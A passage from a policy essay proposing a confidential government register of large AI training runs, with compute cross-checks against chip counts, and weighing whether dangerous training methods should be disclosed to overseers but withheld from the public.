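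### A confidential register of large training runs

The main thing missing from the publication record is a denominator. A register of large training runs could supply part of one, as the registration of clinical trials did for medicine. Before each run above a set amount of computing power, the developer would tell the overseer

- the start date and the planned amount of computing power
- the purpose of the run
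- whether it uses a training method that the developer has not described in public.

Afterwards, the developer would add the actual computing power used and say whether it had released the model. The overseer would keep the entries secret and publish only totals. If companies registered 30 runs in one year and marked 12 as using undisclosed methods, the share would be 40%. If they marked 30 of 50 the next year, it would rise to 60%. This share would measure withholding directly, which no count of papers can do.

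The AI Act already contains a small part of such a system. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or once it becomes clear that it will. But the notification is about whether the model is powerful enough to fall under stricter rules, and does not include a yes-or-no answer about undisclosed methods.

A register with a computing-power threshold would miss many of the techniques that researchers find in small experiments. A lower threshold would cover more experiments but create more paperwork. Companies could split a run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, so it should apply to the total computing power used for a model. The definition of an undisclosed method would need examples, or one company would report every small adjustment and another would report nothing.

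The overseer could check the computing figures against the number of chips a company has. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. For 100,000 of them running for a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

If the registered runs add up to 5 × 10²⁶, they account for about 40% of the total. The company should be able to explain the rest with customer use, smaller experiments and idle time. This check could reveal a large unregistered run, but it could not show whether the company had answered the question about methods honestly. For that, the overseer would need to read training records or interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 47-author framework described by MINT Lab, similarly argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

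### Whether some methods should stay unpublished

Some methods could do harm if published, so an overseer's interest in detecting withholding does not mean that every method should be public. A technique that makes training ten times cheaper would let many more groups train powerful models, including some that would remove the safeguards. Detailed instructions for making a model better at designing pathogens or breaking into computers would be worse. Publication is also irreversible, so a mistaken decision to publish is worse than a mistaken decision to wait.

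An overseer that rewarded companies for openness alone would pressure them to publish such methods. Evaluators also have to decide how much of their own findings to share. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators document their methods and limitations but withhold sensitive details that could enable misuse or make the evaluation less valid.

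People who favour disclosure can reply that overseers can be given information that is withheld from the public. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The EU's Model Reports make a similar distinction between officials and the public.

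This answers the argument about dangerous methods fairly well, but it creates other problems. A government office that holds descriptions of every company's best techniques would be an attractive target for spies. The risk would be smaller if the register recorded only that an undisclosed method exists, and inspectors could read the details on the company's premises. Officials may also lack the expertise to recognise an important method, or become too close to the companies they supervise. Outside researchers could not correct the officials' mistakes without seeing the evidence.

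The overseer has to be open about its own work. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, said such oversight should happen "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). An overseer could meet much of this demand without revealing any method. Each year it could publish how many undisclosed methods companies had reported, how many they had withheld for safety and how many for competition, and in how many cases it disagreed with the company's reason. Unlike outsiders, an official who had read a method could judge whether publishing it would be dangerous.
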